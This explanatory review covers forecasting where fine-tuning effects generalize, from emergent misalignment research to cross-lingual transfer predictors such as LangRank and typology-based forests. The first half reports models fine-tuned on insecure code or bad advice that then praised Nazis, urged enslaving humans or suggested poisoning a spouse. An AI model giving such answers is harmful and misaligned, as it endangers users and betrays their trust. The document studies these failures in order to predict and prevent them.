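# Forecasting where a fine-tuned behavior will generalize before deployment

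## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a general text generator into a chat assistant, teach a model a specialist task, or make it refuse dangerous requests. The effects often extend beyond what the dataset covers. Safety training in English may change how a model answers in Hindi, and training on faulty code may change its advice about marriage. A behavior's reach is the set of languages, domains and contexts in which it appears after fine-tuning, and how strongly it appears in each. Developers usually discover the reach by testing the finished model. Researchers increasingly try to forecast it instead, at first for languages and more recently for values and unwanted behaviors.

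Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with example responses, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those responses more probable. In preference-based fine-tuning, raters mark which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other, either directly or through a second model trained to score responses as the raters would. Both forms can update every weight in the model or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

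### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of unexpectedly broad generalization dates from February 2025. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests and responses. Every response contained a security vulnerability, and nothing labeled the code as unsafe. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes praised the Nazis or called for the enslavement of humans, and one answer suggested that a user tired of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The researchers used the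 term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that show why the result was hard to foresee. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure responses but changed the requests, so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so training on code, even vulnerable code, was not enough to produce that effect. A forecaster who looked only at the responses could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one, because the responses were identical.

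The two headline rates differ because their questions were chosen differently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure afterwards, because they drew interesting behavior, while the lower figure comes from 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how a model would answer a question that wasn't picked for the behavior it drew.

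Other groups have since reproduced the effect, though not in every model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training models on insecure code and on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some of the model's own responses. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment on four large models and scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4o fell from 93.2 to 67.7 after insecure code and GPT-4.1 from 93.3 to 41.9, while both held steady after secure code. The open model Qwen3 fell by 32 points after insecure code but also by 11 after secure code, so part of its decline came from fine-tuning itself. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open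 models twice each, with different random seeds, and found the effect in both runs for only two of them, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Because the effect of the same 6,000 examples varies by model, a forecast has to name the model as well as the data.

### Behavior rates and the transfer matrix

A forecast usually predicts a behavior rate, which is the share of a model's sampled responses to a given set of prompts that show the behavior. Language models answer partly at random, so researchers sample many responses to each prompt, often 100, and have another language model judge each one. The measured rate depends on the prompts and the judge. For example, Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge than the original experiment, which did not count a mere wish for more power as misaligned.

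A prompt is in-domain if the fine-tuning data covers its subject or language, and out-of-domain otherwise. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unsafe medical advice. The in-domain rate was how often these models gave unsafe answers to medical questions, and their rate on do-it-yourself questions was an out-of-domain rate. A side effect is an out-of-domain change that the developer did not intend.

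A transfer matrix is a table of such measurements. The rows show what researchers trained on, the columns show what they tested, and each cell gives the measured effect. In the invented example below, a model initially refuses 10% of harmful requests in each of three languages. A developer fine-tunes three copies of it to refuse more, using a different language for each copy. Each cell gives the rise in the refusal rate, in percentage points.

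| Fine-tuned on | Tested in English | Tested in Hindi | Tested in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Hindi | 55 | 75 | 15 |
| Yoruba | 30 | 20 | 70 |

The diagonal, from 80 down to 70, holds the in-domain effects. Each row shows how far one training run generalizes. English training, for example, carries over well to Hindi and hardly at all to Yoruba. The matrix need not be symmetrical, and here Yoruba training has a larger effect on English than English training has on Yoruba. Real matrices show the same kind of asymmetry. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 0.642 out of 1 on Chinese after training on Japanese, but 0.451 on Japanese after training on Chinese. The distance between two languages is the same in both directions, so a forecast based on distance alone would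 have given both cells the same value.

A predictor is any quantity or model that estimates cells of a transfer matrix without running the training needed to measure them. It may be as simple as a count of shared vocabulary or as complex as an AI system that reads the dataset.

### What the forecaster may see

Forecasts differ in what the forecaster knows beforehand, and a score means little without that information.

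A data-only forecast uses the dataset and the model from before fine-tuning. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on this task with a benchmark called AlignmentForecastBench. The models receive a sample of the data, a description of the target model and a failure such as deception, and they estimate the probability that fine-tuning would make the failure more common. This kind of forecast is the most useful to a developer, who can change the data before paying for a training run, but it is also based on the least information.

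A forecast from precedents adds measured results from other models or languages. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the forecaster also received a table of results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same data. Similarly, a developer could use the completed English and Hindi rows of a matrix to estimate the Yoruba row. Precedents cost money because someone has to train and test the models.

A forecast from the in-domain rate comes later still, after the developer has fine-tuned the model and tested it only on the training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, for a given pair of domains, the rates in the two domains tend to fall along one line across many models, after a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A developer can use this line to estimate the likely rate of unsafe do-it-yourself advice from the measured rate of unsafe medical advice. This reduces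 testing but not training, and it works only for pairs of domains where the line is already known from earlier models.

### Scoring numbers and scoring probabilities

Suppose a predictor had estimated the six off-diagonal cells of the invented matrix before anyone measured them, and had also given a probability for each cell that the rise would exceed 25 points.

| Trained on → tested in | Forecast rise | Measured rise | Probability given to a rise above 25 | Above 25? |
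|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Hindi | 50 | 50 | 0.9 | yes |
| English → Yoruba | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | no |
| Hindi → English | 45 | 55 | 0.8 | yes |
| Hindi → Yoruba | 10 | 15 | 0.1 | no |
| Yoruba → English | 25 | 30 | 0.4 | yes |
| Yoruba → Hindi | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | no |

Pearson correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and here it is 0.90. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how well the predictor ordered the cells. It is 0.83 here because the predictor swapped three pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

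R squared (R²) measures the size of the errors. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances between the outcomes and their mean. The errors in the table are 0, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 10 points, and their squares add up to 350. The measured rises have a mean of 30, and their squared distances from it add up to 1,750, so R² is 1 − 350/1,750, or 0.80. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0.

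These measures can give very different results. If every predicted rise were 20 points higher, both correlations would stay the same, but R² would drop to −0.57, worse than guessing the mean. A good ranking is enough for a developer deciding which language to test first, but one who has to keep a behavior rate under a fixed limit also needs the predicted level to be right. Published R² values can also mislead, because when researchers fit a line to the same points on which they score it, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation and cannot go below zero, however poorly the line would predict new cases.

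Two other measures, AUROC and the Brier score, apply to the last two columns. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case where the effect occurred above a random case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Three cells rose by more than 25 points and three did not, so there are nine pairs to compare. The forecaster ranked eight pairs correctly but wrongly put Yoruba → Hindi above Yoruba → English, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. The squared differences in the table add up to 0.71, and dividing by the six cells gives a score of 0.12. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

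AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Halving all six would leave AUROC at 0.89 but raise the Brier score to 0.23.

Plain accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, is misleading when the outcome is rare. In Chen and colleagues' test set, fine-tuning caused the failure in only about 22% of cases, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time without predicting a single failure. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, as for any forecaster that gives every case the same probability. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy on a test set resampled so that half the cases are failures, where always answering "no" scores 50%. On the original test set, a forecaster that always answered 0.22, the overall frequency, would get a Brier score of about 0.17. That is the score to beat, rather than the easier 0.25 that comes from always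 answering 0.5.

### Why the test cases must be new

A transfer matrix contains far fewer independent tests than cells. In the three-language example, each language appears in four of the six off-diagonal cells. The behavior transfers little to Yoruba from either of the other languages, so a predictor given one low number in the Yoruba column could estimate the other almost correctly without accounting for why English and Yoruba differ. If a few random cells are hidden and predicted from the rest, a predictor can score well this way.

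The error can be large enough to produce a spurious finding. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, studied 17 languages, which make 272 ordered pairs, with each language in 32 of them. In one experiment, Rahbar took an internal signal for correct grammar from one language, added it to the model's activations while the model read another, and tested whether the benefit shrank as the two languages became less alike. Treating the 272 pairs as independent gave the trend a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about six times in 10,000. Rahbar then shuffled the language labels, which keeps all the pairs of a language together, and the p-value rose to 0.155, too high to count as evidence of a trend by the usual standards.

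Biologists who predict which proteins interact faced the same difficulty. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs by whether both proteins, one, or neither appeared in the training data. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* cites the reason for this sorting, which is that predictors of gene pairs had scored significantly better when the genes in the test pairs had also appeared in the training data.

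The remedy is a held-out test, which scores a predictor on languages, models or datasets that played no part in building it. Holding out a language means removing its entire row and column from the transfer matrix. The score can depend heavily on how much is held out. For a 24-language matrix, *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.705 when one language of each pair was new to the predictor and about 0.41 when both were.

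The same goes for models. Mukherjee and colleagues' lines fit the pooled results with an R² of at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of domains they plotted. When they predicted each model from a line fitted to the other models, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable of their 17 models along with a separate group of datasets, so every test case combined an unfamiliar model with unfamiliar data, as it would for a developer preparing to fine-tune a new model on a new dataset.

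## Why should training on one kind of input change behavior on another?

A language model uses the same weights for every input, so an update that fits an example about code also changes the computation behind answers about marriage. Some researchers explain which other behaviors change by tracking the effects of single training steps. Others compare the solutions that training could reach and ask why it tends to reach one that applies broadly. The two approaches lead to different predictors of generalization.

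### The effect of one step

Take a simplified model whose output f(x) is a single number, such as a score that rises as the model becomes more likely to refuse request x. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the output on x would change if that weight increased. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Let g be the rate at which the loss on x changes as the output rises. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is g∇f(x), and gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against it. With learning rate η:

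change in weights = −η g ∇f(x)

For a small step, the output on another input x′ changes by roughly the inner product of ∇f(x′) with this change, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Substituting gives:

change in f(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) g, where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives the version for language models, which output a probability for every item in a vocabulary. K becomes a matrix (the empirical neural tangent kernel), and an extra factor converts raw scores into log-probabilities. The approximation error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

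Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of the refusal score on x is (2, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose also that g is −1, so the loss falls as the refusal score rises. One training step then adds 0.2 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second.

| Input | Gradient | K with x | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | (2, 1) | 5 | +0.50 |
| Near | (2, 0.5) | 4.5 | +0.45 |
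| Unrelated | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | (−2, 0) | −4 | −0.40 |

Training the model to refuse x increases refusal on the near input almost as much as on x, has no effect on the unrelated input, and makes the model more likely to comply with the opposed one. In this one-number model, K is the same in both directions, but real transfer matrices are asymmetric. The asymmetry can come from g, which is large for examples the model gets badly wrong and close to zero for those it already fits.

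Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. Training on a 4 raises the probability that the network reads a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly affects digits that look different. They then fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of responses other than the training target for each question. Rephrasings of the target became slightly more probable at first and less probable later. Answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more probable, which may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate by reusing parts of an unrelated answer. Responses can be similar in this sense without having similar meanings. Training on one ChatGPT response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, however different their content.

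Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preferences without a separate scoring model. When DPO lowers the probability of a response that was already unlikely, most of the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely, and nearly everything else becomes less likely too. A predictor for DPO would therefore need the model's initial probabilities as well as K.

### From one step to a whole run

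Fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps or more, and the gradients change along the way. If K stayed constant, a forecaster could compute it once on the starting model and add up the effects of the steps. Ren and Sutherland say a constant K might be too strong an assumption for language models, and they assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) shows that regularization can bring fine-tuning close to the constant-K case, but it also cites earlier results in which fine-tuning did not behave that way. When a model learns new features, the gradients of two inputs may begin to overlap even if they did not at the start.

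The optimizer also affects how training on one input changes behavior on another. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which rescales the step for each weight using that weight's recent gradients. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so both weights in the example above would move by the same amount. If each rose by 0.1, the near input would gain 0.25 and the opposed one would lose 0.20, but the "unrelated" input would now gain 0.10.

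Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the account with this first Adam step on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The outcome was a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, on 75 clusters of prompts unrelated to the training data. In 69% of clusters, the step computed from insecure code raised the margin more than the step computed from the same code with an educational request. However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and ordinary harmless chat data pointed toward misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did.

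The first step predicted how far each cluster's margin would move over 375 steps of training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of that accuracy arose because some prompts move easily whatever the training data, and because both datasets raised the margin on average. In sampled answers, the models trained on educational code were misaligned slightly more often (4.5 to 8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%). Although the gradient predicted well which prompts would move, it was a poor guide to which dataset was dangerous.

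*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer link between insecure code and harmful answers to non-coding questions. The gradients of the original insecure code examples were more similar to the gradients of the harmful answers than those of the secure examples were, with an AUROC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. A developer could not have calculated these scores before the insecure-code training, because both models had already gone through it and the harmful answers were their own.

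### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extend the gradient argument to a complete training run on a few examples. They consider how strongly outputs on another population of inputs respond to a move in each direction that the gradients of those examples can push the weights. The weakest of these responses is γ, the "tangent-space overlap". Let e be the size of the initial errors on the training examples, and s the largest change in the outputs on those examples that a move of length 1 can produce. The weights must move at least e/s to fit the examples, so the mean squared change in outputs on the other population is at least (γe/s)², up to a constant factor.

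Keeping the weights close to their starting values does not remove this limit. In a small attention network, penalizing weight movement made the weights move much less, but high overlap still produced large spillover. However, the theorem does not closely describe the fine-tuning of a language model, because it covers squared-error loss and assumes that the weights move so little that the gradients barely change. The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the weakest of an increasing number of directions. The bound limits only the size of the change, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict whether the new behavior will be worse.

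Awasthi and colleagues also argue that distance between inputs cannot explain spillover, because spillover grew in their experiments as they moved the test population further away. They did this by increasing the population's variance up to 80-fold while keeping the same mean. In a linear model the gradient is the input, so the more distant inputs also had longer gradients and would respond more to any step. The result is evidence against raw input distance as a predictor, but the experiments did not test distances between a language model's internal representations.

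### Why training settles on a broad solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only on medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced such a narrow model and compared it with the broadly misaligned one that ordinary training yields in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Soligo and Turner describe the procedure in an earlier research post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad advice to medicine. The model was still broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and when that share was low enough to remove the general misalignment, the model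 gave bad medical advice in under 5% of answers.

A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, kept the bad behavior within medical advice. During training, the penalty kept the model's predictions on non-medical advice close to those of the original chat model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, models could look equally narrow, but broad misalignment reappeared when the researchers scaled up the trained weights.

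They made three such pairs of narrow and general solutions, using LoRA adapters of two sizes and a single vector added to the model's activations, and compared them on three properties:

- **Efficiency** is how low the loss on the medical data gets for a given size of the trained weights. The researchers rescaled each solution to a range of sizes. The general one reached a lower loss even when each was at its best size, and it usually needed a smaller size to do so.
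- **Stability** is how well the solution withstands disturbance. Adding random noise at right angles to the trained weights raised the loss faster for the narrow solution. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.
- **Significance** is how much a solution of a given size changes predictions on pretraining data. The general one changed them more.

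A reader of the post objected that a lower loss is unsurprising, because any extra penalty tends to worsen a model's fit to its main data. The reversion test partly answers this objection, because the narrow solution did not last without the penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without a penalty by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and domain. None gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

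It is less clear why the broad rule should fit medical data better. One suggestion in the comments on the post is that a model with a narrow rule has to classify each question as medical or not. If it assigns only a 95% probability that a question on jaw pain is medical, it gives the bad answer a lower probability, which raises the loss. A model that gives bad advice on everything doesn't have this problem. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

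### Is the broad solution equally broad everywhere?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the misalignment spreads unevenly and that its strength on a given prompt can be predicted before training. They averaged the original model's internal activations on the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. All the test prompts could plausibly receive a harmful answer. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so answers to prompts further from the training data tended to be less harmful. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was −0.07.

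The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the method would do on a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before calculating it, and they reported the layer of each model where it was strongest, although many other layers showed the same trend. The method also failed on small changes in wording. When the researchers paraphrased eight standard questions or appended random tokens to them, harm scores varied widely, but their correlation with distance stayed between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the original model's activations predicted the scores better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it required harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used before training.

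The same experiments are evidence against a single general misalignment solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in activation space. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets that share an advice format. In an Olmo model, the medical and financial directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical advice and insecure code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. When the content was the same, datasets written as code produced about half as much misalignment as those written as advice. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the effect depends on the structure of the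 dataset and the difficulty of its tasks.

These findings are compatible with Soligo and colleagues' main result, because a broad solution can be easier to learn than a narrow one and still affect behavior most on inputs similar to the training data.

### What a predictor should measure

If broad solutions win because they fit the data with a smaller weight change, a predictor should estimate how well a broad and a narrow rule would each fit the planned dataset, and how large a weight change each would need. At present, this requires training a model on each rule, which defeats the purpose of a forecast. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues said that their measures lacked a strong theoretical grounding and that they had not validated them for prediction.

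Li and colleagues' evidence suggests that a predictor should measure the distance between the training data and the prompts of interest inside the original model. This takes little compute because it only requires running the model on both. But a dataset of good medical advice can have the same prompts as one of bad advice, in which case both sets of prompts are equally far from the prompts of interest. Distance between prompts can indicate where misalignment will be strongest if it occurs, but forecasting whether it will occur requires taking the responses into account.

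Under the gradient account, a developer can forecast a side effect by comparing the update that the training data would cause with the update that would make the unwanted behavior more likely. Both should be calculated on the original model with the optimizer that the developer plans to use. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs by using only the last four blocks of the network, so compute need not be an obstacle. The developer needs examples of the unwanted behavior, which limits the method to side effects that someone has already thought of. For transfer between languages, the behavior of interest is usually known in advance, and shared vocabulary may serve as a rough substitute for gradient similarity because languages that share words also share some of the weights that training updates.

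## How well do typology and shared vocabulary predict transfer between languages?

Researchers who work on languages with little training data have long needed to forecast transfer. To build a grammar tool for a language with no annotated text (the target), they can train it on a better-documented language (the source). How well the tool works depends heavily on the source, and trying every candidate takes a lot of work. It takes less work to predict transfer from linguists' existing records of how thousands of languages differ, or from the words that two languages share.

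### LangRank

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built LangRank, a system for choosing which source language to transfer from. They first trained a model for every pair of source and target languages in a set and recorded its score. They did this for translation into English, grammatical parsing, part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on) and entity linking (matching a name in a text to an entry in an English knowledge base). Translation alone required 2,862 pairs. They then trained LangRank to rank the sources for each target, using only features available before any training.

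Some of these features, such as relative size and shared vocabulary, describe the datasets. Word overlap is the number of distinct words found in both datasets, divided by the sum of the two vocabulary sizes. Two vocabularies of 1,000 words with 300 words in common have an overlap of 300/2,000, or 0.15. Subword overlap applies the same formula to the word fragments that models split text into. The other features are six distances between the languages: geographic, genetic (how far apart they are on the family tree), syntactic, phonological, sound inventory, and one that combines the rest.

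The ranking model consists of 100 small decision trees built by gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree splits the cases by simple tests, such as whether the genetic distance is below 0.4. Lin and colleagues tested the model on one language at a time, leaving that language out of training. Their measure, NDCG@3, covers only the first three recommendations and gives the most credit for the best source. A perfect list scores 100, while a list that starts with the second-best source and continues with two from outside the top ten scores 35.

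| Ranking method | Translation | Entity linking | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap alone | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 52.3 |
| Genetic distance alone | 24.2 | 50.9 | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| Syntactic distance alone | 14.8 | 46.4 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| LangRank, distances only | 32.6 | 58.1 | 16.6 | 59.6 |
| LangRank, dataset features only | 53.7 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 65.0 |
| LangRank, all features | 51.1 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 65.0 |

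LangRank with all features beat each feature used alone on all four tasks, although its tagging score was still low. Relative dataset size was almost useless by itself, scoring 3.7 on translation, but LangRank's decision trees often used it in combination with other features.

For translation from Bengali, the best two source languages were Hungarian and Turkish, which are neither related to Bengali nor spoken nearby. LangRank recommended both because they had worked well for many other target languages. For entity linking in Telugu, the best source was Hindi, but LangRank recommended Amharic, Oromo and Malay, which ranked 6th, 40th and 7th. Its training data for that task covered few target languages, none of them similar to Telugu.

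### What the language databases record

LangRank takes its distances from URIEL, a collection of linguistic databases converted into vectors, which researchers usually access through a tool called lang2vec. One of URIEL's main sources is WALS, the World Atlas of Language Structures, which has 192 typological features, or properties of languages, ranging from word order to tone. Grambank, a newer database, records 195 grammatical ones for several thousand languages. Its compilers chose features whose values almost never follow logically from one another.

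There are several ways to turn such records into a distance. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, use a simple one, the share of features on which two languages differ, counting only features recorded for both. Here is an example with five features:

| Feature | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic word order | subject–verb–object | subject–object–verb | subject–verb–object |
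| Words like "in" and "on" | before the noun | after the noun | before the noun |
| Adjective | before the noun | before the noun | after the noun |
| Numeral | before the noun | before the noun | after the noun |
| Tone distinguishes words | no | no | yes |

English and Hindi differ on two of the five features, so their distance is 0.4. English and Yoruba differ on three (0.6), and Hindi and Yoruba differ on all five (1.0). Missing data can change these distances. If the database had no entry for Yoruba numerals, the calculation would skip that feature, and the distance between English and Yoruba would drop to 0.5 because they would differ on two of the remaining four features.

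In *Less is More*, Ng, Hoang and Lee (2025) report that 87% of the values are missing from URIEL+, an enlarged database covering 4,555 languages and 800 features. Many features also overlap, so a distance that weights them all equally counts some properties several times. When Ng, Hoang and Lee selected 300 features and filled the gaps statistically, LangRank's scores rose by 7.8% on average. Blaschke and colleagues calculated their own distances after finding that the ready-made ones in the lang2vec software wrongly gave some languages the maximum distance from every other language.

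### Rebuilding a transfer matrix from typology

The 24-language matrix that Harmsen and colleagues tried to predict comes from *ATLAS*, a larger study of pretraining (the initial training of a model on large amounts of text). Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on one language helps a model learn another. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of the target language and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on an equal mix of source and target text and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If the source text neither helps nor hurts, the second model needs 84 billion tokens and the transfer score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63)/42, or 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

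Longpre and colleagues made these measurements only for pairs among ten languages. They estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 matrix with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees grown on random samples of the data. The forest's inputs came from an experiment that took less compute, in which they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time and tracked the loss on the others. Its estimates had an R² of 0.85 in cross-validation, but that test held out random pairs instead of whole languages, so it is weak evidence of accuracy for the 28 languages with no measured pairs. Only seven of the ten measured languages are in Harmsen and colleagues' subset, so at most 42 of its 552 cells can be direct measurements, and the rest are the forest's estimates.

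Harmsen and colleagues trained their own random forest on the 387 features in WALS and Grambank. For each pair of languages, it received the source's features, the target's features and a list of the features on which they differ. Because the source and target are separate inputs, the forest can predict a different score for each direction of transfer. They compared it with simpler predictors and with a second forest that received five facts about each language: its script, family, branch, region and amount of Wikipedia content.

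| Predictor | Correlation with transfer scores |
|---|---|
| Typological similarity alone | 0.037 |
| URIEL's six distances | 0.095 |
| Word overlap | 0.142 |
| Subword overlap | 0.222 |
| Forest on five non-typological facts | 0.620 |
| Forest on typology | 0.705 |
| Forest on five facts, nested tuning | 0.571 |
| Forest on typology, nested tuning | 0.580 |
| Forest on typology, both languages new | 0.405 |

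The typology forest's R² was 0.49. All rows except the last come from tests in which one language of each pair was new.

Typological similarity alone and the typology forest use the same databases, but similarity has a correlation of 0.037 with transfer and the forest has one of 0.705. Asymmetry explains part of this difference. Longpre and colleagues found almost no relation between a language pair's scores in its two directions (a correlation of −0.11), so even the best possible symmetric distance could reach a correlation of only about 0.67. Typological similarity falls far short of that limit, and its correlation is only 0.27 even when the two scores are averaged to remove the asymmetry.

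The forest can also learn which languages are good or bad sources in general. Five of the 24 languages (Korean, Japanese, Welsh, Mandarin and Pashto) have average scores as sources between −0.75 and −1.22, while the other 19 average between −0.23 and about 0. Identifying those five is enough to capture much of the pattern without comparing any two languages. When one language of a test pair also appears in the training data, it appears in 44 training pairs, so the forest can use its features almost as a label for that language. This probably explains why five basic facts, which also come close to identifying a language, did nearly as well as 387 grammatical features.

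Harmsen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that hundreds of correlated features all carry one coarse signal. As evidence, they note that accuracy held up when they removed every language of one script or one family from training. However, most test pairs in those experiments still included a language seen in training. When both languages were new, R² fell to 0.14. Even that may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the forest's settings partly by its results on this test.

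The choice of settings also explains the drop to 0.580. The researchers tried 168 combinations of settings, such as how deep the trees could grow, and chose among them using scores on the held-out languages, so the test was not fully held out. When they instead repeated the selection within each training set, a method called nested tuning, the typology forest scored 0.580 and the forest on five facts scored 0.571. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance with 24 languages. For a developer adding one new language to a set already measured, 0.58 is the better estimate of accuracy, and there is no clear evidence that detailed grammar predicts transfer better than a few basic facts.

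Adding three well-documented languages, Telugu, Thai and Indonesian, raised the correlation for pairs of new languages from 0.405 to 0.514. Also adding Central Kurdish, which has only 8% of its Grambank features recorded, lowered it to −0.012.

Shared vocabulary was a weak predictor of transfer, although sharing a script, a related property, clearly matters on average. In Longpre and colleagues' matrix, language pairs that share a script have a mean score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs, and the researchers suggest that shared word fragments are a main reason. But scores vary so much within each group that a model based only on whether the scripts match reached a correlation of just 0.138.

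### Is English a good source, or just a well-supplied one?

English is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 targets in the main version of Longpre and colleagues' matrix. This could be because of the language itself, or only because of the amount and quality of English text. Their dataset has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but 7.9 billion of Hindi. A mixed model trained on 84 billion tokens, half of them Hindi, goes through all the available Hindi about five times. With English as the source, it would go through 1.5% of the available English and repeat none. Models learn less from repeated text, so the English and Hindi rows of the matrix differ in data as well as language.

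Harmsen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts transfer between two languages from the number of Wikipedia articles in each, whether their scripts differ, and the genealogical and geographic distances between them. They then subtracted the model's predictions from the observed transfer and ranked the source languages by the remainder. English fell from first place to eleventh, and Marathi and Filipino rose to the top.

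The correction is too weak to support a new ranking. The linear model explained 12% of the variation in the scores the researchers fitted it to and none in held-out scores. When they shuffled the transfer scores and repeated the procedure, 5.5% of runs gave the top language at least as large a lead over English as in the real data. English still fell in the ranking when they estimated the correction on held-out data, so raw rankings are suspect, but this doesn't establish that Marathi is the best source.

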